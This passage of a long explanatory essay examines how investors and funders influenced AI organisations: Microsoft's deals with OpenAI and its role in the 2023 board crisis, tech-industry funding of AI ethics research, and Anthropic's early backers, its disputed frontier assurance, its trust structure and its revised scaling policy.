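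Microsoft doesn't seem to have steered OpenAI towards language models, since OpenAI was already working on them and that work was part of what had worried Scott. Microsoft's money let OpenAI do that work on a much larger scale. It's harder to say whether another company would have paid. Nadella testified that nobody else was willing to fund OpenAI, though in 2018 Zilis had reported interest from several large companies. None of them had signed anything, and OpenAI's need for computing was growing fast.

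The January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw, sets out the main terms of the three largest investments.

| Agreed | Amount | Cap on Microsoft's return | What else Microsoft received |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive right to supply computing; exclusive licence to sell one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Wider rights to sell OpenAI's technology |
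| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | Further rights to the technology |

The 2019 licence barred OpenAI from releasing the model it covered as open source during that year. Being less open was the founders' own idea, but the contract made it an obligation. When Microsoft licensed GPT-3 in September 2020, Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes from a meeting the next month show Microsoft's own executives worrying that they were "effectively owning" it, and Nadella saying they needed to think through Musk's perspective.

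The caps in the table add up to $92 billion, the same return that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited in a January 2023 memo to the company's board. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called this figure a target, but it appears to be the most that Microsoft could then have received under the caps. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

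By 2022 Microsoft was also influencing what OpenAI's staff worked on. Mira Murati, then a vice-president, wrote in her notes that the goal people mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it before Microsoft made its next investment, of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business with large companies. This is better evidence of influence than the general closeness of the two firms, because a change followed a specific demand. But the demand reached the staff through Altman, who may have wanted the revenue anyway and used Microsoft as a convenient reason.

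In August 2022 Altman gave Nadella, Scott and a few senior researchers a private demonstration of GPT-4 at a dinner in Gates's home. Nadella, who had suggested the gathering, described it in a draft chapter for a book about AI. Talks about the $10 billion investment were under way that summer, so the demonstration may have reassured people who were already inclined to invest.

The deal also affected Microsoft's own research. Nadella called it a "one-way door", because Microsoft couldn't afford separate supercomputers for OpenAI and for itself and had to take scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. In April 2022, according to GeekWire, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its early personal computers, and Microsoft later overtook it.

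### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They hadn't consulted Microsoft. Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Minutes after the announcement Nadella rang Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board eight months earlier, to ask if he knew more. The Information, which reported the call, described Hoffman as an "informal emissary" between the two companies.

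Microsoft's leaders formed their view of the dispute quickly. Two days later, Scott told colleagues that Sutskever, one of the four directors, had been increasingly at odds with Altman, according to Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). Tasha McCauley, another of the four, later testified to several other reasons for the dispute, including that Altman hadn't told the board about ChatGPT before its release or about a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without a required safety review.

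By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and whoever followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and compensating them for their shares would cost roughly $25 billion. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that he was ready to hire Altman. He testified that he hadn't wanted this outcome, but that the worst outcome would have been losing the staff to competitors.

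Many employees had already told Altman and Brockman that they would resign. Microsoft's offer made that threat more credible, because employees could leave together and keep their pay and access to computing. The offer probably strengthened Altman's position, but it wasn't the only reason he returned. Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

On 21 November Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Smith what they thought of possible new directors. GeekWire listed the names, some of which the court had initially redacted but which became public during the trial. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Scott called her a "strong strong no". Nadella also objected to the investor Bing Gordon, whom Scott had suggested, because of Gordon's ties to Amazon. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation,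 who joined the board the following March.

Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Smith thought Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary, was too "mercurial" and risky. Altman said he would accept Summers to save the company and asked whether Microsoft could accept him too. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers joined the board. Nadella has since pointed out that Altman began these discussions and that OpenAI's board was free to ignore him. Both points are true, but Altman was negotiating his return and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so its objections carried more weight than ordinary advice.

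None of the people Nadella suggested for OpenAI's board had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, he replied that safety wasn't the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to make sure it didn't "blow up". Before the crisis, the old board had considered four safety specialists: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dan Hendrycks and Ajeya Cotra. All but Hendrycks had advised or worked for Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner testified that Altman had helped deadlock the board over adding a safety expert and generally preferred people with start-up experience. When Altman returned, he asked Microsoft's executives about new directors, and people connected to Open Philanthropy lost much of their influence on the board.

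Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's new board but gave it up in July 2024, after regulators in Europe and the United States expressed concern about its influence over the company.

### Microsoft's defence and its present stake

Microsoft's main defence against Musk was that OpenAI had promised in each contract that the deal would not breach any obligation to anyone else. Wetter testified that Microsoft's checks had found no conditions attached to Musk's donations. Nadella said that Musk had his phone number but never used it to object to the investments of 2019 and 2023 or to the GPT-3 licence. He also argued that the partnership had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world. Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that he didn't know of any full-time employees at that nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants it had made.

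The judge had thrown out two of Musk's claims against Microsoft before the trial. The remaining one, that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust, failed with the other claims at trial when the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

Microsoft and OpenAI have loosened their partnership twice. Under the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft exchanged its capped claim on profits for about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on new cloud work. An independent panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI, a decision previously left to OpenAI's board alone. Microsoft would keep its rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel decided. Six days after completing the deal, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS.

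In February 2026 Microsoft stayed out of OpenAI's funding round of up to $110 billion, which included Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI's 110B raise and says 'we're still good'*. Two months later Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again. OpenAI can now sell its products on any cloud, although they will normally appear on Azure first, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap of $38 billion, according to The Information. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so a declaration of AGI wouldn't end them.

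Microsoft has also returned to the plan Gates favoured in 2019. At its 2026 developer conference, it introduced seven AI models of its own, including a reasoning model trained without OpenAI's models, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

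## Technology firms and academic research on AI ethics

Critics make a similar complaint about AI ethics research, that people with money and a stake in the outcome helped decide what the field works on. Some of the people involved are also the same. In September 2016 five technology companies announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit where companies and outside groups would discuss how AI affects society. Three of its founders, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, had helped organise the San Juan meeting 20 months earlier.

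### The Partnership and the fund

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI, and Apple soon joined them on the board. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) promised an open forum and best practices for the field's hardest ethical questions.

Companies and nonprofits hold equal numbers of seats on Partnership on AI's board, according to the organization's *Transparency and Governance*. Companies can't tie their main donations to particular projects, and directors don't decide what individual reports conclude. These rules make it hard for a company to dictate a finding, but they do less to keep companies from influencing which subjects are studied, because the board approves the overall research strategy and every new member.

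In January 2017 a group of donors launched the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund with $27 million. GeekWire reported that Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, Pierre Omidyar's investment firm, gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. Hoffman and Omidyar had both figured in the early plans for OpenAI, Hoffman as a donor and Omidyar as one of the possible overseers on Sam Altman's list.

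The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center hosted the fund, whose mission was to support research that "advances AI for the public interest", according to Harvard Law School. The two hosts received $5.9 million of the first $7.6 million in grants, the MIT Media Lab announced. Nearly three-quarters of the fund's money came from the fortunes of two technology founders, though no technology company was among the original donors. The fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI.

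### Ochigame's account

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics under Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director. Ochigame stopped in August 2019, when Ito admitted taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty to a child prostitution charge. Ito then resigned because of Epstein, rather than any dispute about AI, from MIT and several boards, including the board of the Knight Foundation, one of the fund's donors.

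In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, December 2019), Ochigame argued that companies promoted "ethical AI" to keep the discussion on voluntary principles and legally required technical adjustments that cost them little, rather than on legal restrictions or bans, and that universities made this look respectable. That year, for example, four American cities banned the use of facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

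The most detailed evidence concerns bail. In November 2018, the Partnership's staff asked its academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill. The bill would end cash bail and expand the use of software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded that courts shouldn't use such software at all, because it is trained on records of arrests and convictions that reflect biased policing. The Partnership's draft set out minimum requirements for using the software responsibly.

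The four researchers urged Ito to take the lab out of the Partnership. He agreed with their complaint and told the hedge fund chairman David Siegel that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". But Siegel was also a potential donor, and the lab remained a member. In January 2019, Ochigame heard Ito and Suleyman discuss how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said their intentions had been better.

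Ito and Suleyman didn't respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. The Partnership had already answered the criticism of its draft by adding that many experts thought no one could justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession", which was easy to make because none of the Partnership's major companies sold bail software. But that also weakens the argument, because if the companies had no such product to protect, profit doesn't easily explain why the Partnership preferred safeguards to a ban. Its staff may have thought that a moderate statement was more likely to change the law.

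Ochigame also went too far in describing AI ethics as a field "conjured by a corporate lobby". *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) recounts that the area's main conference, now called FAccT (for fairness, accountability and transparency), grew out of workshops that began in 2014. Ochigame's own interview with the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork suggests a less dramatic kind of influence. Dwork, the lead author of an influential 2012 paper on algorithmic fairness, had long worried about discriminatory advertising, but managers at Microsoft, where she worked, gave her a reason to work on that problem rather than another. They encouraged her to pursue it because the company was building an advertising system and wanted to avoid trouble with regulators.

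Ito told Ochigame that he informally advised Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, on which AI ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should fund. Ito once asked Ochigame's opinion of a professor. Open Philanthropy similarly relied on its technical advisers, but it published its reasoning, while Schmidt's foundation seems to have left no public record of Ito's advice.

The human rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, after about a year as a member. It wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" there, and that it hadn't seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult outside groups systematically. It also wanted a ban on technologies such as facial recognition used for mass surveillance, and recognised that the Partnership would never support one because its members were so varied. Access Now's account independently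 supports Ochigame's view that the Partnership had little effect on its corporate members, but it isn't evidence that anyone suppressed Access Now's research.

Most of the industry's critics stayed in the Partnership on AI after Access Now left. The Partnership's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) still lists as partners the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, a research group that has become one of the industry's harshest critics. Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's revenue that year, and philanthropy supplied the rest. The Partnership is small compared with its founders, with revenue of about $9 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

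### Counting the money: "The Grey Hoodie Project"

Ochigame described one laboratory. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to find out how common such ties were. They listed all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched the professors' websites and CVs for mentions of money from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI.

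One study of professors' financial ties to technology firms used two measures. The first counted only direct funding, such as grants and awards, while the second also counted graduate fellowships, internships, consulting and past jobs. The study classed anyone who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020 as an ethics researcher. Many professors had published too little about their funding to be classified, so the results depend heavily on whether they are included.

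| Faculty | Number | Direct funding: known cases | Direct funding: everyone | Any tie: known cases | Any tie: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 49 | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The 97% figure represents 32 of 33 people and leaves out another 16. It is probably too high, because people with ties were easier to classify. One internship on a CV was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required enough information to rule out every tie. But some professors who seemed to have no ties may have had grants they didn't list.

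Ethics researchers were no more likely than AI researchers in general to have received direct funding (58% in both groups). The companies seem to have funded AI departments broadly, and nothing in the figures suggests that they singled out potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because the companies' general interest in AI might explain the result. They didn't measure how much anyone received, or whether funded professors wrote different papers from unfunded ones.

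The case that technology firms influence academic research on AI ethics rests mostly on a comparison with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused cancer, cigarette companies published a "Frank Statement" promising to cooperate with public health experts, and set up a committee to fund independent research. Most of the committee's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the lawyers who helped choose projects rejected proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous. The companies could then point to the universities they supported as proof of good faith. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that technology firms responded to public anger in a similar way after 2016, with ethics centres, research grants and sponsored conferences.

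"The Grey Hoodie Project", a paper comparing technology companies' funding of academia with the tobacco industry's, acknowledges that it can't show the companies intended to manipulate anyone, since the proof against tobacco firms came from internal documents that lawsuits made public. It argues that funding can bias research even if no company intends it, because applicants adjust their proposals to suit the funder. Google used a version of this argument in 2017, when it dismissed a critical report on its academic funding because Oracle, a competitor, supported the group that wrote it.

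The paper also discusses the analogy's limits. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, the damage from an algorithm is harder to identify than a death from lung cancer, and researchers often need a company's cooperation to study its systems. The writers also admitted choosing tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, after colleagues had insisted that peer review was enough protection. Disgust at cigarette companies isn't evidence about Google, though it may have won the paper readers. One of the two writers, Mohamed Abdalla, had interned at Google and received money from an institute that gets about a third of its funding from industry.

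These numbers stop in April 2020, but people still use them, sometimes without the qualifications. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) repeats that a "large majority" of computer science faculty have had money or jobs from large technology firms, which is true only of faculty whose ties were known. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 opinion pieces (59%) about AI's effects on society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with such a tie. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, describe this as 59% of papers on the subject "in top AI journals".

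### FAccT and the dismissal of Timnit Gebru

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) examined corporate influence on the FAccT conference in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. Its sponsors in 2021 included DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Twitter and OpenAI, as well as several foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms. In 2020, Facebook entertained conference attendees at a restaurant in Barcelona.

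Their main example is a paper the conference published in 2021, which audited hiring software made by the company Pymetrics. A team at Northeastern University tested the software and found that it met an American guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, if half of the men who apply pass the screening, for example, at least 40% of the women must pass too.

Pymetrics paid a university team to audit its software and set the scope of the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The paper disclosed all this, but Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They may be right, but they had no evidence of what would have happened. They also objected to the marketing, and this objection is stronger because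 it depends only on what Pymetrics did.

In 2021 the same conference published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper critical of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote it, had co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions, and in early December Google ended her employment. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

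Three weeks later, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual checks on papers. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. The sensitive topics also included bias in Google's services, China, the oil industry and systems that recommend content. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from "the real challenges". Google declined to comment.

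TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* connected the review policy to Gebru's departure, but three employees told Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin that it had begun in June, before she was dismissed. Her dismissal showed other employees what might happen if they refused to comply.

Google told named authors to change or withdraw particular papers, which is much firmer evidence of control than anything in the academic cases, but it concerns employees. Abdalla and Abdalla cited the "positive tone" instruction as a sign of what might happen to university researchers, and it probably does affect those who write papers with Google's staff. No similar instruction to an independent grant recipient is known. Google also failed to stop *Stochastic Parrots*, which appeared at a conference that DeepMind helped fund.

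### How well the capture claim holds up

Capture, in the sense that companies can keep criticism out of the research they pay for, hasn't happened in AI ethics. FAccT accepted Young and colleagues' attack on its own sponsors and organisers, and from 2022 it asked authors for more detailed funding disclosures. In 2025 it held a session on corporate capture in military AI. Microsoft gave Data & Society, a research institute founded by danah boyd, its first grant. More than a decade later, a colleague of boyd's presented their joint paper at FAccT, arguing that the people who fund and build AI seek to sustain "networks of power and wealth" (boyd, 2026, *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*).

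A subtler version of the claim is that companies tolerate critics because being seen to engage with them is good for their reputation. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes a "mutual dependency", in which academics draw their material from the companies' failings and the companies make the subject seem important by taking part. This is plausible but very hard to disprove, since both silence and loud criticism would fit it. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), by Laufer and colleagues, reports an anonymous survey of 60 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers. One respondent said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask" inside companies. This version is easier to check, because if money has that effect on universities too, funded and independent researchers should be studying different things.

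Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, compared actual and disclosed industry ties in a neighbouring field. They took 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and looked for funding, joint work or employment involving Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years. About 49% of the papers had such a tie, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Only 21% of the authors had ties, and the best-connected tenth accounted for 79% of the total years of company support.

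Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and scarce in research on how the platforms work. Company money may have drawn attention towards users' behaviour and away from product design, or companies may have chosen to support people who already studied users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't claim to have shown which came first. Research on mental health and political behaviour, where companies also have a lot to lose, had about the expected share of papers with ties.

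No comparable study of AI ethics research seems to have appeared since 2020. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that little research exists on how sponsorship affects academic conferences in general. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) covers scientists' use of AI and finds that those who acknowledge computing credits from AI companies work more with closed models. But credits from OpenAI naturally lead people to use OpenAI's models, and researchers who already wanted those models may have been more likely to apply.

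Better disclosure would help. In the social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public records of company funding and found that the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

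## Anthropic's first investors and what they were told

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. His sister Daniela, the vice-president for safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined him at a new company, Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The founders worried that OpenAI wasn't on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

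Much of Anthropic's early money came from people who already knew its founders or shared their fears about AI. Some of those people, and others close to them, came away believing that Anthropic would not build models more capable than the best already in existence. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models, and it listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

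### Money from an existing circle

Several of the founders had known one another for years. Chris Olah recalls, in a conversation Anthropic published, that he met Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan when he was 19, on his first visit to the Bay Area, and later worked at the desk next to Amodei's at Google Brain. Jack Clark, then a journalist, met Amodei at a conference in 2015 and tried to interview him.

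Anthropic's lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who had put money into DeepMind and paid for the San Juan meeting. He met Amodei through MIRI. He had offered to fund OpenAI's safety research and regularly met Amodei and others there, but he never gave it any money. When he heard that Amodei was leaving, he got in touch immediately. He declined to say what they discussed, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

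Anthropic announced its first funding round on 28 May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). Dustin Moskovitz invested in it, but not through Open Philanthropy, which Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was then running. Sam Bankman-Fried, who led the second round, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Caroline Ellison ran his trading firm, Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh was an FTX executive, so half of the six backers Anthropic named for that round came from his companies. According to press reports, Jaan Tallinn had once lent Alameda about $100 million and recalled most of it in 2018.

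| Date | Amount | Main backers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, James McClave, Eric Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Bankman-Fried (lead), Ellison, Singh, McClave, Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| Early 2023 | $300 million | Google |
| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital (lead) |
| From September 2023 | Up to $4 billion at first | Amazon |
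| October 2023 | Up to $2 billion | Google |

Amazon has since raised its total commitment to as much as $33 billion, some of it conditional on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment. At the listing price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion.

Accounts of Tallinn's position differ. He led the first round but took no board seat. He wanted someone he trusted on the board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser became a director and stayed until 2024. In a 2026 podcast, the physicist Steve Hsu said he thought Tallinn had a permanent observer seat, and also asked whether Tallinn had played a part in a recent decision by the company. Tallinn answered "not directly" to the question about the decision and neither confirmed nor denied having the seat.

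### The case for being at the frontier

Tallinn had doubts about his investment from the start. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", because another competitor might make everyone go faster.

In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic argued that safety research needs an organisation that both has large models and cares about safety. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, which would make them impossible to study in small ones. Researchers also need a capable model to test some safety techniques. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and a weak model is too poor a critic to learn much that way. Training large models soon cost more than philanthropists were likely to pay.

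This is a good argument for having models near the frontier, but a much weaker one for releasing a model that beats everybody else's. Anthropic acknowledged the tension and wrote that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology in the name of safety. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for research before offering it to the public. In a podcast that year, Amodei said that companies like his shouldn't be "racing ahead", and that Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

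People who want Anthropic to lead outright must also assume that its restraint would slow the others very little. Karnofsky does, because he thinks many developers don't want to slow down at all and would eagerly fill the gap if everyone worried about the risks left the industry. Some defenders likewise argue that a boycott by worried researchers would leave the work to people who worry less. Critics answer that Anthropic's founders helped scale up OpenAI's GPT models before they left, and that each additional serious competitor gives the rest a reason to hurry. The two sides mostly disagree about what Google and OpenAI would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

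### What people remember Amodei saying

Moskovitz gave the most important account of a private assurance. In an online post that has since been taken down, he wrote that Anthropic had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. At least two people who discussed the post had understood the policy as a firm commitment, and one of them later raised it with Anthropic employees.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist well known among AI researchers, then described coming away from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 with the same impression, in more detail. Gwern understood that Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only "second-best" models and wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up. A critic of the company later reported, secondhand, that Singh, the FTX executive, had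 understood the policy in the same way. The critic also says that Anthropic's leaders made the promise to prospective employees.

But Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that before joining he never thought the company had ruled out advancing the state of the art. He understood the strategy to be advancing models' abilities for the sake of safety research and thinking carefully about when to release them. Some employees told the person who asked about Moskovitz's post that there had never been an explicit commitment, though staying behind the state of the art might have been the company's working priority a couple of years earlier. None of the founders appears to have said publicly whether Amodei gave the assurance.

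A leaked 2023 pitch to investors seems to contradict what Moskovitz was reportedly told. Anthropic predicted in the pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". One critic argued that Anthropic must have misled either these investors or Moskovitz. But Gwern remembered only a promise not to release the best model first, which would still allow Anthropic to build it. Gwern pointed out that a company could hold better models in reserve, release just enough to match its rivals, and still deter newcomers from spending billions to compete. Both statements could therefore be true in principle, though it's hard to imagine many investors putting in a billion dollars on the understanding that the product would always be second best.

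Anthropic's releases were consistent with the assurance for about a year. The company held Claude back until March 2023, several months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its peers. Anthropic's defenders noted that Opus was only slightly better than GPT-4, which was a year old, and did worse than a newer version of GPT-4 on some tests. This defence doesn't apply to later models, which have often been the most capable available when they came out.

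Amodei may have changed his mind. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Anthropic hadn't caused the acceleration around the start of that year, but that once it had happened, the company "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". If he meant the plan he described in October 2022, ChatGPT's success a month later would have been an obvious reason to drop it. Anthropic doesn't seem to have told the people relying on the plan.

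Moskovitz and Gwern are credible because they describe much the same policy, and Moskovitz, as a shareholder, had no obvious reason to make it up. Amodei probably told people something close to what Gwern wrote down, but no known document from the time establishes whether he meant it as a promise.

The public evidence also doesn't show that the assurance raised any money. Moskovitz invested in May 2021, but the date of his conversation with Amodei isn't public. Gwern's conversation took place after both early rounds had closed. The belief that Anthropic would stay slightly behind may have helped recruiting more than fundraising, since many safety researchers were reluctant to join a race. Critics also make this point, and complain that the company benefited from a misunderstanding it never corrected.

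### A trust in place of trusted people

An assurance like this depends on the person who gave it. Anthropic also set up a formal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains how the October 2026 listing documents divide control through five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Rights |
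|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no share of profits |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors; no share of profits |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No general vote |
| E | Other employees | A vote on limited matters; no share of profits |

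The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it can replace a majority of the board with people who would. The founders decide by majority among themselves how to cast their single Class F share. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders even if they all agree, but the founders need the trust to appoint a majority of the board.

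In the filing, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A structure designed to reduce the need for personal trust now relies on it again, though that trust is spread over seven people. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

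The trust also drew on the founders' circle. Its first trustees included Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, and its current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a former managing director of GiveWell. They had relevant experience, and it made sense to choose trustees who cared about the mission. But outsiders who doubted that circle had little reason to find the trust more reassuring than the founders.

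Critics doubt that the trust uses its power. They say it was slow to appoint directors and that Anthropic's leaders have considerable influence over its choices. One of its picks, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, had no visible record of concern about catastrophic risks from AI. An employee who joined in 2021 disputed much of this, pointed out that the trust has formal control, and said they would resign if Anthropic abolished it without a good replacement. The company has also used an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nomination and governance committee, whose seats stock exchange rules usually reserve for independent directors.

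Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have studied firms that gave guardians of a mission the power to override investors. Fortune (2026) lists only three such firms: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes Ben & Jerry's as a failure and OpenAI as having already melted down once. OpenAI's directors clearly had the legal power to remove Sam Altman in 2023, but they couldn't keep him out. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they used their power against a popular chief executive.

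### Dropping the promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined levels of dangerous ability. The company promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards for a level weren't ready. Hubinger thought the policy made Anthropic's strategy clearer. Some people who remembered a promise to stay behind the frontier thought the company had quietly replaced it with permission to lead, as long as it did so safely.

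In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that a company's promise to halt training means little if its competitors continue, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. Under the new version, Anthropic might still delay a dangerous model when it has a clear lead. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* interprets this to mean that "if rivals catch up, all bets are off", and quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as blaming the AI companies themselves for the race.

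Kaplan's reasoning fits the case for having a safety-minded company at the frontier. If the others will go ahead regardless, stopping alone gives up influence and may not reduce the danger. But Anthropic also had serious competitors in 2023, when it made the promise, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. The change also exposes a weakness in relying on conscience. The employee who defended the trust had listed a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy as another reason to quit. Another participant in the discussion asked what could count as a violation if the company could rewrite the policy first.

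Anthropic still says it would like the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes an essay of 12 September in which Amodei called for this and argued that even "an extra year or two" spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. This is compatible with Kaplan's position, because a call for a collective slowdown leaves Anthropic free to continue if nobody else agrees.

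In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, from general release. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to the idea that AI companies won't regulate themselves. The decision resembles the policy Gwern had described, but Anthropic's stated concern was what people might do with this model, and the company had already built a system ahead of the public frontier.

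### Did the early backers buy influence?

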